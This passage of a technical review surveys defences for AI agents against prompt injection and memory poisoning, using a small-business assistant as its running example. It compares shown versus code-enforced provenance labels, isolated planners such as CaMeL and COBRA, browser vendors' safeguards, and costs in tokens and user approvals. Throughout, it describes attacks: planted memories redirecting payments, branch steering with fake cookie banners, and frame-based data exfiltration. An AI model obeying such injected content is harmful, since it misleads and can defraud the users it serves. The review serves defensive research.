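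The taint caused problems even without an attacker. When a detail was marked untrusted, Sonnet asked the user about it, but the next merge could mark the answer untrusted too. Of Sonnet's 130 questions, 55 were about something the user had already told it.

Finer tracking avoids much of the excess tainting that broad tracking causes, but somebody or something has to decide which source supports which claim. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message behind each memory, and ordinary code then assigned the label. The labels matched the reference labels 98.7% of the time, and only 0.6% gave a memory too much authority. That is encouraging, but the test didn't include attackers who tried to mislead the model. No method yet avoids both excess tainting and reliance on a judgement that an attacker may be able to influence.

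### Labels the model reads and labels that code enforces

A developer can show a label to the model as a warning, or have ordinary code check it before the agent acts. Warnings are much easier to add. Argha reports in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* that one kind of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3% when agents were warned that another agent had written their stored context and that it might be out of date. AAIF calls this a large improvement and "a terrible security boundary", which seems right, because the warning still failed a third of the time.

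Maloyan and Namiot gave a model a stored note containing an attacker's web address, along with OpenClaw's security warning. When the user asked for the "daily health-check" mentioned in an email, in 19 of 20 trials the model scheduled a job that would report to the attacker. Xu and colleagues tried writing the source into the text of each memory, but every attack still succeeded when a small Llama model had written the memories. A gate that checked the same information in code stopped all of the attacks.

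A vague warning can also make models more hesitant about everything without helping them tell good memories from bad ones. When Zhan and colleagues told models that memories might be distorted or unreliable, unauthorised actions fell to 26.2% and legitimate ones to 26.1%. Specific labels worked much better in the same tests, even though the models only read them.

Motwani compared labels that models only see with labels that code enforces, using the same tasks and six current models. Each model faced 150 planted memories. Under enforcement, untrusted memories could not start an action, and the software asked a simulated user before it used an untrusted value. That user approved one in ten of the attacker's values. These are the attack success rates:

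| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about labels. When a trusted and an untrusted memory were both available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The models differed mainly when only untrusted memories were available for an action. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, while Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases. Nora's assistant was in this position in April, because the only number it had was the false one.

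A developer could choose a model that respects labels, but the next update might behave differently. The planted texts were also simple and fixed, so an attacker who adapted them would probably do better against labels that the model only reads.

Enforcement didn't make the careful models less useful, either. With no attacker, Sonnet completed 86% of requests without involving the user when code enforced the labels, compared with 75% when Sonnet saw the labels but code didn't enforce them. The enforced version kept the user's answers separate from untrusted entries, so Sonnet didn't have to ask again.

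Labels also make it easier to remove planted memories. After each run, Motwani withdrew the documents that had contained planted items. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted memories stayed in the store because nothing connected them to those documents. With labels, the software removed them all. It might have removed some genuine memories too, since everything the assistant noted in a session after reading a document carried that document's label.

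The remaining 5% for Llama came entirely from values the simulated user had approved. When that user approved half of the attacker's values instead of a tenth, the rate rose to 15%.

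## Why do web tasks strain isolated designs?

The gates in TMA-NM and similar systems check an action after the agent proposes it. A planner that can't read untrusted text may never propose the right action, because on the web the next step often depends on what a page contains.

Suppose Nora asks her assistant to order 200 padded envelopes from a stationery shop. The checkout page has an instruction to verify her account first, using a one-time code that the shop has just emailed. This instruction is in untrusted content, like the white text on the courier page, but the assistant has to follow it to place the order. A customer review on the same page might contain another instruction, to forward the latest email from Nora's bank for "verification".

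Many test tasks don't raise this problem. An agent asked to pay a bill in a named file can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, from the request alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to change its plan along the way. AgentDojo results therefore provide little evidence of how an isolated design would handle Nora's checkout.

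### One checkout, three designs

With a fixed plan, as in CaMeL, the planner writes a program that finds the envelopes, adds them to the basket, checks out and reports the order number. The checkout returns a request for a one-time code, but the program has no step that opens the inbox, so the order fails. A planner that has learned how online shops work could include a branch for one-time codes, but it would also need branches for a minimum order, a sold-out size and anything else that might come up.

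An agent that replans after each step reads the message, opens the inbox, copies the code and completes the order. An ordinary one also reads the review, and may follow that instead. FIDES also replans, but its planner doesn't see the page. The planner can ask the quarantined reader whether the shop wants a code and then pass the code on through a handle, but it has to come up with that question itself. A strict policy would still block the last step, because the code came from an email.

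In AgentSys, an isolated worker reads the page and has to return an order number. It can open the inbox without the validator's approval but needs approval to submit the code, which the validator probably gives because the call fits Nora's request. If the worker doesn't figure out what to do, it returns an error from a fixed set, and the main agent may never receive any sign that a code was the problem. The worker also reads the review, and if that leads it to try to forward the bank's email, only the validator can block the attempt.

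### What happens when every task needs a new plan

In February 2026, Li and colleagues released AgentDyn, a benchmark built around cases like this. Its 60 user tasks are split equally between shopping, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and daily life. In every task, the agent has to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. Besides one-time codes, the agent may encounter a form to fill in for a discount or a warning to download a colleague's changes before uploading its own. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve more tools and apps.

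Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 560 test cases. Li and colleagues put the attacks where a stranger could plausibly place them, such as in a web page's advertisement rather than its main text.

They tested ten defences on 12 models. Wen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, had already run many of these defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, which makes a comparison possible:

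| Defence | Method | Utility on AgentDojo | Utility on AgentDyn | Attack success on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.2% | 43.3% | 33.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.9% | 38.3% | 47.3% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text with a classifier | 40.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 43.3% | 16.7% | 1.3% |
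| Tool Filter | Limits the tools in advance | 61.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 63.4% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any changes | 58.5% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| CaMeL | Runs a fixed program | 30.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tool Filter, Progent and DRIFT seemed to lose almost no utility on AgentDojo, but they lost most of it here. Tool Filter removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need, such as the inbox in Nora's order. The classifiers have trouble distinguishing "verify your account" from an attack. Progent makes mistakes when assigning permissions for a large set of tools, and over a long task these mistakes block almost everything useful.

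Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, had the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed 55.0% of tasks when there was no attack, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo. The ordinary Llama model completed 10.0% of tasks. Security training is unlikely to make a model five times as capable, so something else about the test may have lowered the ordinary model's score.

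Newer models did well without any defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and only 0.9% of attacks on it succeeded. But these attacks used a well-known template, which Li and colleagues suspect was in the newer models' training data. Attacks adapted to the scenarios raised the success rate to 3.0%, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that even these are weak. With a defence in place, a stronger model didn't necessarily complete more tasks. Under DRIFT, GPT-4o completed 30.0% of tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 1.7%.

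### Three very different scores for CaMeL

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with any of the 12 models tested, so the absence of successful attacks is little evidence that it is secure. On AgentDojo, it completed 29.97% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini in Wen and colleagues' test, compared with 67% or 77% in accounts of its developers' own evaluation.

The choice of model probably explains much of the gap between the two AgentDojo results. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any data, a demanding task for GPT-4o-mini. Policies can also lower the score, as they did in the tests of FIDES, especially when a benchmark has nobody to approve a blocked call. Differences in how each group set up the software may matter too, but these results don't show how much each cause contributes.

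Model strength can't explain the zeros on AgentDyn, since CaMeL also scored zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues blame the fixed program, which is plausible because the type of task is the main difference between the two tests with GPT-4o-mini. Still, a capable planner should be able to anticipate a one-time code in at least some of 60 tasks. Zero for every model suggests that the existing software, which its developers tested on AgentDojo, may also have been a poor fit for the new environment.

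This version of CaMeL scored zero because it can't do these tasks, but planning in advance might still work on the web. Research on agents that operate a whole computer provides some evidence that it can.

### Planning before the screen appears

A computer-use agent clicks and types, ordinarily looking at a screenshot before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes CaMeL-NOVA, in which the planner writes the whole program before the agent takes any screenshots. The researchers argue that although screens vary endlessly, the situations an agent is likely to meet at any one step are fairly predictable.

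The program looks at the screen through a quarantined vision model, checks a prediction about it, and only then acts. Part of the program for Nora's order might look like this:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if verify(screen, "A cookie banner covers the page"):
    click(find("the button that rejects cookies"))
if verify(screen, "The shop asks for a one-time code"):
    code = read_code_from_newest_email()
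    type_text(code)
```

The planner writes the predictions and the actions. The vision model describes the screen and finds buttons, another quarantined model marks each prediction true or false, and the interpreter picks the branch. The planner's system prompt includes advice on cookie banners, failed clicks and similar problems so that it doesn't have to work out common routines from scratch.

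The resulting programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of each program consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. These fallbacks help agents complete more tasks. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in real desktop applications, a simpler version of CaMeL solved 18% within three attempts, and CaMeL-NOVA solved 58%.

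The paper's main claim is that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure is based on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. With isolation, it solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt. Repeated attempts are acceptable in a test, but in real use they could place Nora's envelope order five times. The researchers also limited the undefended model to 15 steps, which lowered its score on the full benchmark from a published 58.1% to 37.7%. The comparison therefore mostly excludes longer tasks, which are probably the hardest to plan without seeing the screen.

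The planner mattered much more than the vision model. With each of three very different vision models, the system solved between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. Among nine planners tested on a smaller set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, solving 12, while weaker planners left out the fallbacks. Better models should therefore improve blind planning without any change to the design.

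### Steering between permitted branches

A program that branches on what is on the screen gives an attacker a new way to misdirect the agent. In branch steering, the attacker puts false content on the screen so that the agent takes a branch the planner wrote for another situation. Unlike plan injection, this leaves the plan unchanged.

In one demonstration, the researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program contained a routine for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. CaMeL's usual policies do little to prevent this. A policy can allow or block a call to `send_email` based on its recipient, but a click might close a banner or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

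The researchers tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake banner when the code marked the frame as an advertisement, but missed it in a type of advertisement where the attacker could change that label. The second used other models to check the vision model's answer. It did not reliably tell fake cookie banners from real ones without also blocking harmless tasks. Another attack got past both defences by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model gave a plausible but false answer about where to click.

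In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more widely, using 74 attack configurations. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA. The researchers chose attacks that exploit values and branches, so these figures don't show that isolating the planner is generally useless. On another benchmark, CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 injection attacks.

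Eight of nine attacks intended to add an action from outside the plan also succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, although a fixed plan should prevent this. Perhaps a planned click triggered something unforeseen on the page.

### Limits for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues propose a system called COBRA, which sets limits on each branch in advance. For Nora's order, it would work as follows:

1. The planner writes a branching program from her request and from descriptions of the shop's site that she has approved. A description lists what the site can do, such as place an order, and the fields in each request.
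2. A trusted model attaches limits to each branch. The branch for one-time codes might be allowed to contact only the shop's verification page.
3. The vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter picks a branch.
4. When a click causes the browser to send a request, ordinary code checks the request against the branch's limits before it leaves the computer.

The last step avoids the ambiguity of clicks because the request identifies the site and the operation. If a fake banner leads to a site outside the branch's limits, the request fails.

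COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs. The benchmark suits COBRA, since each group of attacks targets one of its components. COBRA's limits are clearer on WASP, an outside benchmark of attacks on web agents. Without site descriptions, COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, so it blocked all 5 attacks that led to another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With descriptions, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of text in a permitted comment, which COBRA doesn't check.

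Few sites publish such descriptions, and an automatic crawler produced complete ones for only 18 of 25 website tasks. A model also writes the limits. When the researchers checked 30 cases by hand, the limits were right in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one. COBRA also can't enforce a limit on the price if the shop's order request lists the items but not the total.

COBRA asks the user when an important value could come only from untrusted content. It completed 10 of 11 tasks when a simulated user supplied the missing value, but none when the user told it to use the value already on file. Nora would expect that second kind of instruction, such as "send it to my usual address", to work.

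Zingrillo and colleagues also measured how much performance remains when the same model does the planning and the looking. These are the shares of 361 computer tasks solved within five attempts:

| Model | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |

COBRA kept about three-quarters of Sonnet's performance and three-fifths of Kimi's. UI-TARS, a small vision model, scored 36.8% under COBRA and 23.5% alone, but under COBRA it used GPT-5 as its planner.

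Many failures come from screens that the planner didn't anticipate. One remedy is to write five plans and merge them into one program before the agent starts. Of 55 tasks that had needed between two and five attempts, merged programs solved 27 on the first attempt. Merging is more useful to Nora than repeated attempts, because the agent places the order only once.

### What browser makers have deployed

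Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the main planning model in Google's browser agent reads page content and is therefore vulnerable to injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. CaMeL partly inspired this design, but in CaMeL the isolated model writes the plan instead of reviewing actions.

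Like the validator in AgentSys, the critic can still be influenced indirectly through the action it judges. It also checks actions against the request, so a payment to Harrow's false account could look like what Nora asked for.

Chrome's design also keeps two lists of sites for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that sees no untrusted content decides which sites go on each list. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted site, such as an advertisement, the browser hides that frame from the model. This would remove the fake cookie banner if the advertisement came from a different site. However, the first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may click and type.

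Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and it is designed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same combination of critic, site limits and human approval.

OpenAI's Atlas browser relies more on training. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for injections, which the company then uses to train the agent. One injection, hidden in an email, made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. It recommends using the agent without access to the user's accounts where possible and checking confirmation requests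 carefully. In a statement that Willison quotes, it also advises limiting logged-in use to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison worries that layers of partial defences create a false sense of security.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data. The setting, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, turns off agent mode and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that an injection has fewer ways to send data out. Without agent mode, Nora's assistant couldn't order envelopes.

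Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven browsers in early 2026. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's content. In their attack, a malicious page displays another site in a frame, and an injection tells the agent to copy the frame's content into a form that goes to the attacker. They carried out the full attack on Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for it, assuming an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because their agents could do less. The most restrictive browsers gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format.

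These measures differ in whether they keep untrusted text away from a model or only limit what the agent can do after reading it:

| Measure | Untrusted text it keeps out | Actions it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-NOVA | All screen content, from the planner | Anything outside the plan |
| COBRA | All screen content, from the planner | Requests outside the branch's limits |
| Chrome's critic | Web content, from the critic only | Actions that don't fit the request |
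| Chrome's list of readable sites | Content from unrelated sites | None by itself |
| Chrome's list of writable sites | None by itself | Clicks and typing on other sites |
| Confirmations in Chrome and Atlas | None | Payments, messages and similar steps |
| Atlas without account access | None | Actions in the user's accounts |
| Lockdown Mode | None | Agent mode and live web access |

Restricting actions during a session doesn't protect what the assistant remembers afterwards. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found the conditions for memory poisoning in some of the browsers they tested. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting of that name doesn't stop injections from appearing in stored pages or uploaded files, and it doesn't change how memory works. If Nora turned the setting on and uploaded a courier's price list with a false account number, ChatGPT could still remember the number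 after she turned the setting off.

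## What do these designs cost in money, time and user attention?

Model providers charge by the token, and most of these designs use extra tokens on a reader, a validator or a longer plan. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measures what memory defences cost when nobody is attacking. It counts tokens rather than seconds or dollars, because providers' rate limits inflate delays and prices change. Its token overhead, τ, compares the defence's tokens with those of an undefended agent:

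- τ = T(defence) / T(undefended agent)

If τ is 3, the protected agent uses about four times as many tokens in total.

### Tokens and waiting time

Estimates of CaMeL's token use differ widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini, Wen and colleagues counted 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL and 0.82 million for the undefended agent, a ratio of 7.4. Their total includes the tasks that used the most tokens, which have little effect on a median, and a weaker planner probably writes more programs that fail and need another attempt. CaMeL also completed fewer tasks in their tests, so it used more than ten times as many tokens per completed task as the undefended agent.

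AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens in the same comparison, about four times the total without a defense. Each tool result needs its own worker, but a worker doesn't reread the whole conversation, so token use depends more on the number of actions than on the length of the session.

The design of FIDES gives a rough idea of its cost. Suppose Nora wants an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An ordinary agent needs three model calls: one to request the emails, one to write and send the summary, and one to report back. With FIDES, the planner needs a fourth call to request the summary, and the reader makes a fifth to write it. However, the planner's calls are shorter because the emails never enter its context.

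Delays can grow faster than token counts, because many of the extra calls must run one after another. *AttriGuard* (2026) puts CaMeL's delay at ten to a hundred times that of an undefended agent. The table lists the main figures.

| System | Cost | Compared with | Model or test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | About 2.8 times the tokens, median task | Undefended agent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | *Indirect Prompt Injections* |
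| CaMeL | 7.4 times the tokens, total | Undefended agent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Wen and colleagues |
| CaMeL | 10 to 100 times the delay | Undefended agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | *AttriGuard* |
| AgentSys | 4.0 times the tokens, total | Undefended agent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Wen and colleagues |
| FIDES | Two extra model calls per question to the reader | Ordinary agent | Count from the design | |
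| IsolateGPT | Under 30% overhead for three-quarters of requests | Assistant without isolation | Its developers' tests | Wu and colleagues |
| PerMIT | 0.82 to 1.04 calls per check to a model that does the confirming, plus the reader's calls | No confirmation step | Harmless memory tasks, three models | Jiang and colleagues |
| MemLineage | 0.21 milliseconds to save a note, 0.72 to check eight | No checks | One processor core | *MemLineage* |
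| TMA-NM | 1.3 microseconds per decision | About 2 seconds for a model judge | Timing test | Louck |

Token use is a poor predictor of delay. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DRIFT used slightly fewer tokens than Progent. But *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that DRIFT took 7.3 times as long as an undefended agent on AgentDojo, while Progent took 1.2 times. That paper's own defence, which also isolates the planner, took 3.7 times as long.

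A defence can also look fast and cheap because it stops tasks before they are finished. *ActGuard* (2026) reports times for AgentDyn, the benchmark in which every task needs a new plan. Tool Filter cut the average time per task from 53.5 seconds to 24.6, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 35% to 5%. ProtectAI raised the average time to 101 seconds, and fewer than 1% of tasks were completed under attack.

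### Cheap checks on expensive systems

Memory protection seems to add almost no delay, judging by the last two rows of the table. MemLineage takes 82 microseconds to verify one entry, nearly all of it for the signature, and the gate's policy check takes less than one microsecond. A call to a large model takes between 0.1 and 1 second, by the paper's estimate.

These timings exclude the work of producing the label. MemLineage's simplest labelling method needs no model, but having a second model score each source's influence adds a model call every time the agent saves a note, and that call takes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the save itself.

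PerMIT, which keeps untrusted memories behind handles until someone confirms them, costs more to run because its quarantined reader may need many model calls for a single search. The store may not fit in any model's context, so a model writes code to look through the entries and sends long ones to further model calls. It repeats this until it has an answer or reaches a fixed limit. The rule that keeps the result behind a handle is ordinary code.

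Refusals also cost money, because the agent often tries again. In MemLineage's AgentDojo tests, one setting removed the untrusted text and let the model retry, but the model often proposed the same forbidden payment again. The gate refused an average of 5.17 calls per task. That average fell to 0.33 when the gate instead replaced the attacker's value with a trusted one, so replacement is the better option wherever a trusted value exists.

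TMA-NM can determine in 1.3 microseconds that a payment needs Nora's approval, but the payment then waits until she next looks at her phone. Nobody yet knows how often this would happen in practice.

Storage is a smaller problem. The fixed-size fields in a MemLineage record, such as its hashes and signature, take about 160 bytes, so 10,000 notes need under two megabytes, not counting their text and lists of sources. But producing proofs may become slow as the log grows. A proof took 16 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 299 microseconds with 256 entries. The paper calls this growth logarithmic, but the time rose slightly faster than the number of entries. At that rate, one proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. Storing the tree's intermediate hashes should avoid this.

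### A month of Nora's assistant

Suppose the assistant does 600 tasks a month. In *AgentSentry* (2026), an undefended agent used an average of 4,654 tokens and 17 seconds on a task without an attack. Suppose also that a million tokens cost $3, that one task in ten needs Nora's approval, and that her time is worth $30 an hour. The monthly cost is then:

- C = N × (t × m × p + a × s × w)

N is the number of tasks, t the tokens per task, m the token multiple and p the price per token. The share of tasks that need approval is a, the hours per approval s, and the value of an hour w. These are the model bills alone:

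| Assumed multiple | Tokens per month | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | 2.8 million | $8 |
| 2.8 (CaMeL, lower figure) | 7.8 million | $23 |
| 4.0 (AgentSys) | 11.2 million | $34 |
| 7.4 (CaMeL, higher figure) | 20.7 million | $62 |

Nora also receives 60 approval requests. If she glances at each for five seconds, they take five minutes and cost her $2.50. If she spends two minutes on each, finding an old invoice and comparing account numbers, they take two hours and cost $60. One careful approval therefore costs $1, as much as the extra tokens AgentSys would use on 24 tasks.

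The balance changes when tasks are long. At 50,000 tokens per task, which a session with many web pages could reach, the AgentSys bill would be $360, while the approvals would still cost $60. A delay of ten to a hundred times 17 seconds, or about 3 to 28 minutes, is acceptable for a report Nora wants by morning but not for a question she asks while a customer is at the counter.

### Approvals as a limited resource

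Spending $2.50 rather than $60 also reduces security, because a five-second glance probably wouldn't catch a false account number. Research on browser warnings suggests that attention falls with repetition. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. People still heed some warnings, however. In a 2013 analysis of over 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

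There is less evidence about agents, because researchers have mostly simulated users, as Motwani did. Such tests show how much depends on the user, but not what real users do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats human approval as a drawback in itself, since an agent that has to ask is no longer fully automatic.

Reusing approvals reduces the number of requests. With PerMIT, a person confirms an exact value for a particular tool, and the agent can then use that value with that tool again without further approval. Nora would approve Harrow's account number once. TMA-NM's approvals work only once, so without two trusted sources she would have to approve every payment. But PerMIT's approvals aren't tied to a purpose or a date, so if Harrow closed the account, the old approval would still apply to it.

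PerMIT can also share approvals between users. Once enough people have approved an item, others can use it without confirming it themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users and 122 shared items, this saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%, implying a drop from about six to about four. Raising the number of approvals an item needed from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and cut the calculated upper limit on the risk of accepting a poisoned item by a factor of 58.

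Jiang and colleagues did not measure human effort. They also set the reviewers' accuracy in advance, so their simulation did not account for reviewers getting tired or starting to approve everything. Sharing would help Nora with facts that many people need, such as a national courier's payment details, but not with her local bookbinder's details.

A model can take over some of the checking. Across seven main models, PerMIT's automated verifiers wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of harmless requests when each model checked its own, and 5% to 34% when either of two small external models did the checking. The larger external model was not consistently better than the smaller one. *The Price of Safety* uses a similar measure for memory filters, and points out that a false alarm does no harm if the rejected memory was irrelevant.

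If a verifier handled Nora's 60 requests first and passed on only those it rejected, a 15% rejection rate would leave her with nine to review. That is probably the best use of her attention, but she would never see an attack that the verifier accepted. PerMIT's verifiers stopped every attack in the reported tests, but Jiang and colleagues have not tested them against attackers who keep adapting their text.

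### Upkeep for developers and administrators

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* compares 41 defences by how hard they are to add to an existing agent. Developers can attach 22 of them from outside the agent's loop. Another eight require changes to the prompt's structure, and four require a different model.

Even a defence that is easy to attach needs policies, and the audit of CXI's policy showed how easily they can contain mistakes. AgentSys reduces the work by having a model sort each set of tools once into those that only read and those that can change something. It treats unclear cases as able to make changes. A person should still review the list, because if the model wrongly marks a payment tool as read-only, a worker can use it without the validator's approval.

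Somebody also has to maintain the list of trusted sources. To use MemLineage's repairs, a company would have to connect and label its own invoices, contacts and file indexes. TMA-NM requires information about which sources are independent of each other. When an attacker compromised two sources that shared an upstream supplier, 67% of attacks got past a version that only counted sources, while none got past a version that accounted for the shared supplier. An administrator would have to keep this information up to date as suppliers merge or change their software. Louck suggests watching the decision log for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in trusted entries from one channel.

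Signing keys need similar care. An early version of MemLineage let a new key silently replace an existing one, so a partly trusted computer could have presented an attacker's key as Nora's. The current version refuses duplicate registrations and has a separate command for changing keys. The software also has to keep the old public key, or it will reject every note signed before the change.

Labels can be wrong because of ordinary programming errors. Jiang and colleagues found one in the sending block from *Trojan Hippo Bench*. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the sending tool checked another. In two of the configurations they tested with GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded. Using a single shared record and testing every tool that can bring in outside text would be safer.

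In MemLineage, the signature covers the label, so to correct a wrong label the software has to write a new signed entry and then use the lists of sources to find everything derived from the old one. If PerMIT's community disputes an item, new users have to confirm it themselves, but anyone who has already approved it can keep using it. An administrator who discovers a false account number would also have to remove those personal approvals.

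### Deleting what a log must not forget

Suppose a customer asks Nora to delete a note about his illness. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but an append-only log is designed to prevent deletion.

The best available solution is to keep personal data out of the log. MemLineage's log already does this, so the store can erase the note's text. If the text is encrypted, destroying the only decryption key has the same effect.

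The rest of the stored record must be deleted too. It includes a hash of the original source, and if the source was short, such as a phone number, anyone could hash every possible number until one matched. If the other fields remain, someone could also use the signature to test guesses about the missing text. Once the whole record is gone, including its random number, the hash in the log reveals almost nothing. Whether that hash still counts as personal data is a legal question that depends partly on whether anyone can link it to the customer. MemLineage's deletion marker also includes a reason, which should be a neutral code, because a reason such as "customer asked us to forget his diagnosis" would put the information back into the permanent log.

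Copies are harder to remove. The assistant may have used the note in a customer summary, then used that summary in a monthly digest. A list of sources helps the software find both, but only if the agent recorded every link. The note also has to be removed from backups, or restoring one will bring it back.

Louck proposes compacting old log entries after periodic checkpoints, mainly to save space. This could also limit how long personal details stay in the log, but an auditor could no longer examine the decisions behind an old payment. Nora could keep payment records for as long as her accountant needs them and let customer notes expire much sooner.
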